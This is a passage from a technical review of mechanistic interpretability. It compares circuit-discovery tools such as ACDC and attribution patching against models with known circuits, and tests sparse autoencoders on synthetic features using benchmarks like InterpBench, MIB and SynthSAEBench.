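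ACDC is slow because it runs the model again for every edge, and each decision depends on the earlier ones. It can also miss half of a redundant mechanism. When either of two edges is enough to produce the right answer, ACDC drops whichever it tests first, because removing that edge changes nothing, and keeps the other, because removing both would break the behaviour.

### Subnetwork probing: learning what to keep

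Subnetwork probing considers all the components together. Conmy and colleagues adapted it from a method for finding the part of a network that holds linguistic information. Each node gets a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1, and its activation becomes

$$\tilde{a} = m\,a + (1 - m)\,a'$$

where $a$ is its activation on the clean prompt and $a'$ its activation on the corrupted one. Gradient descent adjusts all the mask values to keep the output close to the intact model's while switching off as many nodes as possible. At the end, the tool rounds each value to 0 or 1. This is much like the pruning that Gao and colleagues used on their weight-sparse models, except that they replaced excluded nodes with averages.

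The masks apply to nodes, so researchers count an edge as part of the circuit whenever the circuit includes both of the nodes it connects. The tool therefore cannot leave out an unused edge between two useful nodes. An edge-wise version gives each edge its own mask value.

### Attribution patching: estimating every effect from gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) doesn't ablate anything. It estimates what each ablation would do, using the gradient of the performance measure $m$ (a different quantity from the mask value above). For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

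$$\hat{E}_{uv} = (a_u - a'_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

The difference is how much the sender's output changes between the two prompts. The gradient, taken on the clean prompt, is how sensitive the performance measure is to the receiver's input. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, the method takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. The researcher then ranks the edges by the size of their estimates and keeps as many as desired.

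The estimate assumes that performance changes linearly with the activation, which can be badly wrong. Suppose performance rises with an activation until the activation reaches 1 and then stays flat. The activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so ablating it would lower performance from 1 to 0. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is 3 × 0 = 0.

The integrated-gradients variant (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean values. With six evenly spaced points from 0.25 to 2.75, the gradient is 1 at the two lowest and 0 at the other four. The average is 1/3, which gives the correct estimate of 3 × 1/3 = 1. One version of EAP-IG changes the model's input in steps and recomputes the rest of the network at each step. Another changes the internal activations directly, one layer at a time, which takes longer.

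Scoring edges separately has a limit that better gradients do not remove. Tan and colleagues measure how strongly two edges interact by comparing the effect of ablating both with their separate effects:

$$I_{12} = \Delta_{12} - \Delta_1 - \Delta_2$$

Here $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes in the performance measure from ablating each edge alone, and $\Delta_{12}$ is the change from ablating both. If either edge is enough to maintain performance, ablating one changes nothing and ablating both lowers performance by, say, 1, so the interaction is −1 − 0 − 0 = −1. Tan and colleagues prove that for small changes to the same component's input, the leading part of the interaction depends on second derivatives, which plain EAP omits.

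### Scoring a tool against the answer key

Each of these tools has a setting that controls the size of its circuits, so differences between single circuits would partly reflect differences in settings. Researchers therefore usually score each tool's whole ranking of edges by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC).

Suppose a model has five edges, two of which are in the true circuit. The tool gives those two scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and gives the other three 0.6, 0.1 and 0.05. Pairing each true edge with each false one makes six pairs. The edge with 0.9 outranks all three false edges, and the edge with 0.4 outranks two of them, so the tool orders five of the six pairs correctly and its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

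The area under the curve gives the same number. As we lower the cut-off for including an edge, we plot the share of true edges included against the share of false ones. Including the edge scored 0.9 gives us half of the true edges and no false ones. The edge scored 0.6 adds a third of the false edges, and the edge scored 0.4 adds the other half of the true edges. The area is therefore 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, and a random one has an area of about 0.5.

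### Why hand-mapped circuits could not settle the question

Conmy and colleagues first scored ACDC and subnetwork probing against circuits that researchers had mapped by hand. They ran each tool with KL divergence and again with a task-specific measure, such as the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect names.

| Hand-mapped circuit | ACDC, KL | Probing, KL | ACDC, task measure | Probing, task measure |
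|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Greater-than | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

ACDC was slightly ahead with the KL divergence but well behind on two of the three circuits with the task measure. The choice of measure affected the results more than the choice of tool. It was also impossible to tell how much of the disagreement with the hand-mapped circuits came from tool errors, since Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that these circuits probably include unneeded edges and omit important ones.

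The tests also included two compiled models, one of which computes the same running fraction of "x" tokens as `frac_prevs`. On that model, ACDC scored only 0.68 when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but it recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. This is probably because the attention head relies on token positions, which are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts. Swapping in the corrupted value would then change nothing, while zeroing would remove the information. In the InterpBench models, by contrast, zeroing was the misleading method, so no single kind of ablation was right for both sorts of test model.

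In another check, Conmy and colleagues ran the tools on a "reset" network that had lost what it learned in training. Subnetwork probing could still find circuits there that partly performed the task, especially when it replaced activations with zeros. They took this as a sign that methods that learn masks are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. The later discovery that pruning can find a circuit for a nonsense pronoun task supports this interpretation.

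### The InterpBench comparison

Gupta and colleagues ran five tools on their 16 main semi-synthetic models. ACDC and EAP-IG performed best. The table compares ACDC with each of the other tools. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other tool, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Tool compared with ACDC | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
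|---|---|---|
| Plain EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| EAP-IG | 0.10 | 0.56 |

ACDC clearly beat node-based subnetwork probing, whereas the two had performed similarly on the hand-mapped circuits. Plain EAP did poorly, and Gupta and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between EAP-IG and ACDC. However, every tool except plain EAP beat ACDC on a model that checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters.

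Gupta and colleagues name a test that treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, but with 16 models and an effect of 0.742, that test would give a p-value of about 0.02, not the reported 0.0004. Several of their p-values exactly match values that a paired test, which compares the tools model by model, can produce. ACDC's lead over node-based probing is significant under either test. Its lead over edge-wise probing is significant only under the paired test and is too small to justify choosing one tool over the other.

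Part of ACDC's advantage over node-based probing may also come from the scoring. Gupta and colleagues scored edges, and a tool that masks nodes must include every edge between the nodes it keeps. The edge-wise version of probing can remove individual edges, and it scored nearly as well as ACDC.

### Whether the test was fair to gradient methods

Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the models. They suggest that the gradients are small because training continued until the models responded correctly to every intervention, and that this could explain why subnetwork probing and plain EAP did worse than ACDC, which doesn't use gradients.

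A ranking goes wrong when the gradient on the clean prompt no longer reflects what an ablation would do, as in the example with the flat stretch. Small gradients alone would not cause this, because shrinking every gradient by the same factor leaves the edges in the same order. For classification tasks, Gupta and colleagues gave EAP the cross-entropy loss, which flattens out as a model becomes certain. The gradient of this loss with respect to the right answer's logit is −0.1 when that answer has a probability of 90%, and −0.0001 when it has a probability of 99.99%. If the tool averages over many prompts, the few on which the model is least sure will dominate the result.

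ACDC and subnetwork probing used the KL divergence for the same tasks, so the tools did not all use the same measure. Plain EAP could not have used the KL divergence, because it relies on gradients. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which introduced EAP, explains that the KL divergence from the intact model is zero before any ablation and can never be negative, so the starting point is a minimum, where every gradient is zero. That paper used task-specific measures instead.

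The result shows that plain EAP is unreliable when the performance measure is nearly flat, which can also happen when a language model assigns an easy answer a probability near 1. It does not show that gradient-based methods are unreliable in general, since EAP-IG also uses gradients and did about as well as ACDC on the same models. A fairer test would use the difference between two logits as plain EAP's performance measure, because that difference doesn't flatten as the probability approaches 1.

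*MIB*, the 2025 benchmark that mostly uses ordinary language models, comes close to that test. It includes one semi-synthetic model trained for IOI, with the logit gap as the performance measure. Plain EAP scored between 0.73 and 0.78, depending on what replaced the ablated activations. The two versions of EAP-IG scored 0.71 and 0.81. Plain EAP was not consistently worse on this measure, though one model is not much evidence.

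### When exact testing did worse than chance

The strangest result on MIB's known-circuit model is that measuring the exact effect of ablating each edge, one at a time, scored 0.28, while random scores averaged 0.44. EAP is only a faster way to approximate those effects.

MIB's developers offer two possible reasons. The exact method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. It also tests each edge with all the others intact, which may not predict what happens when many edges are missing together. ACDC partly avoids the second problem because it leaves out the edges it has already removed while it tests later ones, but MIB did not include ACDC. Either way, a closer approximation of the exact single-edge effects would not necessarily find the circuit better.

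For its ordinary language models, which range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, MIB has no answer key. It measures faithfulness $f$ for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and combines the results into one number:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)\rvert \, dk$$

Here $\mathcal{C}_k$ is the circuit a tool finds when it may keep a fraction $k$ of the edges. Faithfulness is 1 when the circuit performs as the full model does. Circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far faithfulness is from 1, so lower is better. The version of EAP-IG that interpolates the model's input had the best CMD on average, but it was among the weaker gradient methods at recovering the edges of the known circuit. A tool's ranking can therefore depend on whether we test for the full model's behaviour or the known circuit's edges.

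### Tools that learn from known circuits

Tan and colleagues used known circuits for training as well as testing. They trained a graph neural network, which passes information along the connections of a graph, on 25 semi-synthetic models and their known circuits. For each edge, the network received the activations and gradients at both ends and learned to predict whether the edge belonged to the circuit. They then tested it on 16 models whose programs and circuits did not match any in the training set.

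The learned finder had a median AUROC of 0.946. The median fell to 0.926 when the researchers stopped it from passing information between edges, so taking the edges' relationships into account helped a little. The finder was competitive with the older tools but not better, and Tan and colleagues do not claim that it was better.

Their reruns of the older tools on the same 16 models are at least as informative. Precision and recall in the table are for circuits with no more edges than the true one. The CMD column gives means, and the other columns give medians.

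| Tool | AUROC, all cut-offs | Precision | Recall | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.054 |
| Plain EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.168 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.138 |

Plain EAP did far better in Tan and colleagues' comparison than in the original InterpBench comparison, so its poor result in 2024 was evidently not inherent to the method. The reason for the improvement is unclear, because Tan and colleagues used a different set of test models and used validation data to decide how to turn each tool's scores into circuits.

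The top of the ranking also depended on how many points Tan and colleagues used to draw the curve. With only ten circuit sizes, as in MIB, EAP-IG had the highest median and ACDC fell below the learned finder. With all available cut-offs, ACDC ranked first.

A tool can have a high AUROC and still identify a circuit poorly, because the true circuits here typically contain only about 6% of a model's edges. Suppose a model has 100 edges, 6 of them in the circuit, and a tool ranks six false edges first and the six true edges next. Each true edge outranks 88 of the 94 false ones, so the AUROC is 0.94, but a circuit made from the tool's top six edges would contain no true edges. In the real tests, tools with an AUROC above 0.95 recovered less than 60% of the true edges when limited to the circuit's true size.

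Researchers suspected that a tool could preserve a model's behaviour without finding the edges the model uses, but they could not test this without known circuits. The last column of the table supports their suspicion. Edge-wise subnetwork probing preserved the models' behaviour much better than plain EAP, yet it found fewer of the true edges. It is trained to preserve behaviour, and it can do that with edges the program doesn't use. A tool's faithfulness score on a language model is therefore weak evidence that it has found the edges the model relies on.

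### A state machine in an untrained network

Tests against known answers have exposed a different weakness in tools that try to recover an algorithm's states instead of its edges. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained 15 small transformers on sequences from a process with four hidden states. At each step the process emits one of six symbols and then moves to another state with fixed probabilities. The symbols reveal a lot about the state in the easy version and very little in the hard version. All the transformers predicted the next symbol almost as well as possible.

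The method under test groups a model's activations into four clusters, treats each cluster as a state and counts how often the model moves from one to another. The table shows the KL divergence between the recovered transition probabilities and the true ones, so lower is better.

| Version | Trained model | Untrained model | Shuffled states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
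| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy version, a transformer with random weights gave nearly the same result as the trained model, because the untrained model's activations already reflect which symbols it has seen. Comparing the trained model only with the shuffled control would therefore make the result look like a success. Training made a clear difference only in the medium version. In the hard version, the method found nothing, although the models still predicted almost perfectly.

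Interventions showed, as clustering alone could not, that the trained model's predictions depend on the information that separates the clusters. This holds even where the clusters themselves are not evidence of learning. Abdullah X replaced a trained model's activation with one from another sequence and measured how much the prediction changed. In the easy version, activations from a different recovered state changed the prediction much more than activations from the same state, with a gap of 0.227. The gap was 0.072 in the medium version and 0.002 in the hard one.

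### What the tests changed in practice

The clearest practical result is that EAP-IG has matched or nearly matched ACDC on known circuits using only a handful of gradient calculations, whereas ACDC requires a separate run of the model for every edge. On a small model, a researcher can run both and compare them. On a large one, EAP-IG is the more sensible default, though these rankings may not hold there.

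Researchers now also use known circuits to help compare new tools. MIB reports scores on its known-circuit model next to the faithfulness results, and has a public leaderboard with a hidden test set for the language models. A competition based on MIB followed in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two strategies worked particularly well for finding circuits: combining the results of several tools, and filtering out components whose contribution to the behaviour was unstable.

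Builders of test models have also had to become stricter. Of Tan and colleagues' 30 new candidate models, 21 failed a check of their behaviour. Without that check, a tool could have lost marks for correctly describing a model that had learned something other than what was intended.

No one has yet used OpenAI's weight-sparse models to test circuit-discovery tools. MIB did not run any tool on them, and neither did Gupta and colleagues or Tan and colleagues. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim came closest, but they used one of these models to develop descriptions of single weights, not to score a circuit-discovery tool. Running ACDC or EAP-IG on the quotation-mark circuit would be an obvious experiment. But that circuit came from pruning, so if a tool's result differed from it, researchers would need new interventions on the intact model to settle the difference.

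## What known features have shown about sparse autoencoders

Researchers have also tested SAEs against known answers, but rarely on the compiled and semi-synthetic models they use for circuit discovery. InterpBench left SAEs out because these models have little or no superposition, the problem that SAEs are meant to solve. Gupta and colleagues point out that such models could in principle be used to test SAEs, because a good feature-finding tool should recover the values that a known circuit computes at each step. For now, ground truth for features comes mostly from board games and from activations that researchers generate themselves.

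### Board games

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. A transcript lists only the moves, so a model that predicts the next move well probably has to keep track of the board. Because researchers know the position after every move, they can list properties such as "there is a knight on F3" in advance and check whether an SAE has latents for them. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, describe the two scores from this work. Coverage is the share of the listed properties that the SAE captures, and board reconstruction is how well someone can rebuild the position from its latents.

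These scores depend on a list of concepts that people wrote. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) object that concepts that make sense to people may not match the model's own computations. For example, a chess model might represent which squares are under attack and store the pieces only indirectly. An SAE that correctly found the attacked squares would then score lower.

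### Generating activations with known features

Researchers can avoid this doubt by doing without a model. They choose the features, add them up to make artificial activations, and train an SAE on the result. Each activation is

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, d_i + b$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength (zero when the feature is off) and $b$ is a constant. Take three features in two dimensions with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and let $b$ be zero. If the first feature has strength 2, the second has strength 1 and the third is off, the activation is (1.5, 0.87). The SAE receives only these two numbers, while the researcher keeps the directions and strengths as the answer key.

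SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, does this on a much larger scale:

1. It draws 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions and pushes them slightly apart.
2. For each activation, it decides at random which features fire. The target rates range from 40% of activations for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest, and some features tend to fire together.
3. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature such as "golden retriever" can fire only if "dog" does, and "dog" and "bird" can't fire together.
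4. It draws a strength for each feature that fires and adds everything up. On average, 34 features are active.

The feature directions overlap, so there is superposition. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Overlap depends mainly on the number of dimensions and grows very slowly with the number of features, which is why 16,384 features can overlap about as much as a billion.

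### Scoring directions and timing

A latent can point in the right direction but fire at the wrong times, so SynthSAEBench scores direction and firing separately. To score direction, it pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest average cosine similarity. That average is called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC).

Suppose latent A has a similarity of 0.7 with feature 1 and 0.6 with feature 2, while latent B has 0.6 with feature 1 and 0.1 with feature 2. Pairing A with feature 1 leaves B with feature 2, for an average of 0.4. The other pairing has a higher average, 0.6, so the MCC is 0.6.

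For timing, the benchmark treats each latent as a detector for the true feature it most resembles. Suppose the feature is on in 100 activations and the latent fires in 120, of which 90 are correct. Its precision is 90/120 = 0.75 and its recall is 90/100 = 0.9. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.9}{0.75 + 0.9} \approx 0.82$$

### What SynthSAEBench found

Several kinds of SAE appear in these tests. They differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents.

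| Kind of SAE | How it limits active latents |
|---|---|
| Standard | Penalises the total activity of the latents |
| TopK | Keeps the $k$ largest latents for each activation |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest latents across a batch, so the number varies between activations |
| JumpReLU | Silences any latent below a learned threshold |
| Matryoshka | Works like BatchTopK here, but smaller groups of latents must also reconstruct the activation on their own |
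| Matching pursuit | Picks latents one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left over |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained every kind except plain TopK, at several levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect SAEs on real language models to have fewer latents than the model has features.

The best F1 score was about 0.88, from a Matryoshka SAE. Linear classifiers (probes) trained on the same activations, with the true features as labels, averaged 0.974. The probes also had a threshold tuned for each feature, and they covered only the 4,096 most common features. Still, a linear readout can detect those features almost perfectly, so the SAEs' errors are not due to missing information. Allowing more latents to be active raised recall but lowered precision, and no setting gave both high recall and high precision.

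The shortage of latents probably explains part of the gap. An SAE that can't represent every feature can reduce its reconstruction error by blending several features into one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this but argue that a good SAE should find clean features even with too few latents, because SAEs trained on real models also have too few.

Reconstruction was a poor guide to feature quality. Matryoshka SAEs had the best features but reconstructed activations poorly, while matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed best and had poor features. To find out why, the researchers varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions, and most SAEs then reconstructed activations less well. Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed them better, even as their MCC and F1 fell. Each latent they add only has to fit what remains of the activation, and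 when many directions overlap, one will often fit by coincidence. Researchers could not have seen this in a language model, because they can't change its amount of superposition or look up its true features.

### Good reconstruction with almost no true features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a more extreme failure. They generated activations from 3,200 random directions in only 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave their SAEs the correct number of latents, 3,200, and the correct target of 20 active ones. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent was above 0.8.

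When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. Yet the BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features and the other two did about as badly, while the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them.

In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four kinds of sparse autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common ones.

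The three features in two dimensions show how this can happen. If the first and second both fire at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). A latent pointing in that direction reconstructs the activation perfectly on its own, but it is 60° away from both true features.

Korznikov and colleagues call their setup simple because the features fire independently. It is harder than SynthSAEBench in one respect: its feature directions overlap more than twice as much because there are so many of them in so few dimensions. TopK's success shows that an SAE can still solve the equal-frequency version. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit on every activation leaves less room for alternative solutions.

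They also ran their four kinds of SAE on SynthSAEBench, where TopK again recovered features best. Matryoshka SAEs came last, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found them the best of their five. The two groups used different training settings and scored directions somewhat differently, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had modified the Matryoshka training to keep more latents in use. It is therefore still unclear from synthetic data which kind of SAE is best. In this rerun, the SAEs that reconstructed better also mostly recovered features better, so reconstruction may be useful for comparing similar SAEs. But good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the features.

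### Random baselines on real models

Nobody can count how many features an SAE has recovered from a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones. An SAE that cannot learn the model's features should fail any test that measures whether it has learned them. In the handicapped SAEs, they froze one part at its random starting values, either the encoder, which determines when each latent fires, or the decoder, which holds the latents' directions. In a milder version, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

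The mildly restricted SAEs scored close to the ordinary ones on several standard tests, including 0.87 against 0.90 on the test of automatic labels. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting direction has practically no chance of lying within the allowed distance of any particular feature. They conclude that an SAE can do well on these tests without learning meaningful directions.

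But a limit of 0.8 still allows a lot of learning. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so a latent that turns as far towards the feature as the limit allows reaches a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ to it. The table adds this calculation to the published results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of the model. Probing measures how well a single latent identifies a concept such as a text's language. Editing tests whether changing some latents can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French.

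| Required similarity to random start | Possible similarity to a feature | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary SAE) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen directions) | About 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The SAE's probing score hardly depends on whether it has learned its directions. Its editing score depends on this somewhat, falling clearly when the directions are completely frozen, but the smaller differences in editing are within the variation between training runs. When the encoder was frozen instead, the SAE scored 0.64 on both tests.

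Korznikov and colleagues say the restricted SAEs match ordinary ones, but in their own significance tests across two language models, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The safer conclusion is that a good score on the probing and editing tests is weak evidence unless it clearly beats a random baseline. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new kind of SAE train such baselines alongside it, and they present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

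TopK's advantage also seems to disappear on real activations, where restricted TopK SAEs came about as close to ordinary ones as restricted SAEs of other kinds did. Korznikov and colleagues therefore suspect that TopK's near-perfect recovery was an artefact of the simple synthetic data.

### Using known features to test the tests

Researchers judge most new SAEs with SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs on language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked whether its scores track actual quality. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench activations, built versions of three SAEBench tests for them, and compared the results with the true MCC and F1. The comparison also included a perfect "oracle" SAE, whose latents are the 4,096 most common true features and whose activations are exactly right.

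One of the three, spurious correlation removal (SCR), starts with a probe that has learned a misleading shortcut. For example, a probe trained to identify doctors from texts in which all the doctors are men may partly detect gender. The test removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. At the standard setting of ten latents, the perfect oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

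Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several probes, such as one for each of four professions. It removes the latents that matter most to one probe and checks whether the other probes still work. Sparse probing, the remaining test, is a version of the probing in the table above.

The next table shows how closely each test's ranking of the SAEs agreed with their ranking by MCC. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

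| Test | Latents used or removed | Agreement with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (combinations of features) | 16 | 0.82 |
| TPP | 10 (standard) | −0.03 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 10 (standard) | 0.65 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 |

At the standard setting, TPP scores are unrelated to the quality of the SAE's directions. SCR scores track quality better at that setting, even though the oracle's SCR score is low. But when many latents are removed, worse SAEs get higher SCR scores. This may be because a perfect SAE holds the unwanted feature in a single latent, so removing many more destroys useful information.

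Tests on a real model support these doubts. Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them repeatedly during training. With 500 latents removed, SCR and TPP scores both fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. At the standard setting, SCR also fell for two of the four. TPP was also very noisy. Across five runs on one SAE that differed only in random seed, the standard deviation of the TPP score at the standard setting was 39% of the mean. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

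Sparse probing was the most reliable of the three, but it can't distinguish good SAEs from better ones. With 16 latents, nearly all the trained SAEs identified single features with more than 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin found that a newer version with 113 datasets instead of 5 was less noisy on real models, but it was also poor at distinguishing variants of the same kind of SAE.

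Another experiment helps explain the results with frozen directions. Chanin took a standard SAE for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder, so that every latent fired at the usual times but had another latent's direction. Both versions of sparse probing and the test of automatic labels gave almost the same scores as before, because they depend only on when latents fire. An SAE with a trained encoder and random directions should therefore do well on them. The editing test uses the directions, and its score fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

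Chanin could not check the editing and labelling tests against ground truth, because artificial features have no meaning in language. The results for the other tests depend on SynthSAEBench, which Chanin helped to create. When Chanin changed how often the features fire or how much their strengths vary, SCR's agreement with MCC at the standard setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. This is more evidence that SCR is unreliable, but it also means results from one synthetic dataset may not hold for another.

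### Whether real features are directions

All these synthetic tests assume that features are fixed directions that add together, but some real features may not fit that description. Gupta and colleagues mention some that seem to be circular, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso discuss features that might lie on curved surfaces. An SAE could do badly on synthetic data because the data leaves out structure that would help it on a real model.

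Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs were designed for exactly the case they simulate, in which features are directions. If an SAE fails in that case, the failure can't be blamed on the shape of real features, and more complicated features are unlikely to make the task easier. Researchers make the same minimum-bar argument for compiled models, and it is persuasive about the basic assumption that features are directions.

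Evidence from synthetic data is less persuasive about the details, because nobody knows how many features a language model has, how often they fire or how strongly they are correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to choose these numbers, and they acknowledge that real networks may have important properties that nobody has thought to simulate. An SAE that would work on a real model could fail on synthetic data that is too crowded. These choices can matter a great deal, since TopK's recovery rates of 99.9% and 43% came from datasets that used the same directions and differed only in how often the features fired.

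### Features computed from a real task

Makelov and colleagues avoid artificial activations by computing features from a task that researchers already understand fairly well. They used indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small and described each prompt by three attributes: the right name, the repeated name and which of the two comes first. For each value of an attribute, such as "the right name is Mary", they computed a vector:

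$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{right name is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

Mary's vector is the average activation over prompts where Mary is the right answer, minus the average over all prompts. Suppose the overall average at some attention head is (2, 1), the average for Mary is (3, 1) and for John it is (2, 3). Mary's vector is then (1, 0) and John's is (0, 2). To change John to Mary in an activation of (2.5, 3.2), we subtract John's vector and add Mary's, which gives (3.5, 1.2).

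Makelov and colleagues call the full set of vectors a supervised feature dictionary. To check that it works, they replaced the real activations with sums of these vectors, which preserved most of the model's performance on the task. They also tested whether an edit like the one above made the model predict the same next word as inserting the activation from a real prompt with the new name.

The researchers then tried to make the same edits using SAEs. An SAE may represent "Mary" with different latents in different contexts, so an algorithm chose one latent to remove and one to add, regardless of what they represented. The researchers also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced. Without this check, an SAE with a separate latent for every combination of names and order could pass the test by swapping the whole activation, even though it had not separated the attributes.

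Standard SAEs were much worse at editing than the supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs came close to it, as did gated SAEs to a lesser extent. Makelov and colleagues also tried SAEs with frozen random directions, which did much worse than trained ones. This result fits the drop in editing that Korznikov and colleagues saw with completely frozen directions, and is some of the best evidence that SAEs can learn directions a model uses.

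The good results came under favourable conditions. The researchers trained those SAEs only on IOI prompts and set the TopK SAEs to use three latents at a time, the same as the number of attributes. Most SAEs are trained on general text, and standard SAEs trained that way did even worse at editing than standard SAEs trained on the task.

Venhoff and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models. They used a form of attribution patching, instead of a hand-mapped circuit, to find where a model processes each attribute. They then tested publicly available SAEs on Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. When Gemma-2-2B had to continue a repeated pattern of names, edits with the supervised dictionary succeeded more than 80% of the time. With two edits, the SAE with about 65,000 latents succeeded in 25% of cases and the one with about 16,000 in around 5%. With 16 edits, the SAEs still succeeded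 in only 40% to 50% of cases. These SAEs were trained on the residual stream, and Venhoff and colleagues adapted them to the outputs of single attention heads, which may have caused some of the failures.

A supervised dictionary is a demanding standard for comparison, but it isn't ground truth in the way synthetic features are, because people choose its attributes. For IOI, they took the attributes from the hand-mapped circuit, which has known gaps. Makelov and colleagues therefore judge SAEs by what their latents can do and don't require the latents to match the supervised vectors. The method also works best on tasks with a fixed template, since someone has to list the relevant attributes in advance.

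### Models whose neurons are the answer key

Models that are sparse by design could provide both known features and activations from real training. No one seems to have trained SAEs on weight-sparse models yet. The closest test is in *Sparse Transformer*, which used the vectors of its model's few active neurons as ground truth.

The researchers compared an SAE, which learns to reconstruct an MLP's output, with a transcoder, which learns to predict that output from the MLP's input. The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower, and the average cosine similarity between its directions and the true vectors was 52.6% higher. This suggests that training a tool on a layer's input as well as its output helps it find the parts of the layer's computation. But the test may have suited the transcoder unusually well, because it has the same basic form as the layers in this model, with many units of which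 only a few are active.

Such an answer key also covers only the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream. If a neuron in the Sparse Transformer responds to several unrelated things, a tool could recover its vector exactly and still not find a feature a person can understand. The same caution applies to transcoders on other models, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many of their features are "neurons in disguise".

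## Whether results on small known models carry over to dense ones

A tool may recover the circuit of a small known model only because the model is so clean. Nobody needs to interpret these models for their own sake, so the tests are useful only if we can use them to predict how a tool will perform on a dense language model.

### How the test models differ from language models

The table compares the compiled and semi-synthetic models used to test circuit discovery with ordinary language models.

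| | Compiled and semi-synthetic models | Dense language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Little or none | Probably a great deal |
| Behaviours | Usually one | A vast number, sharing components |
| Redundancy | Usually one intended mechanism | Often several components that can each do the job |
| Size | Usually a few million weights or fewer | 117 million in GPT-2 small, 8 billion in a small Llama model |
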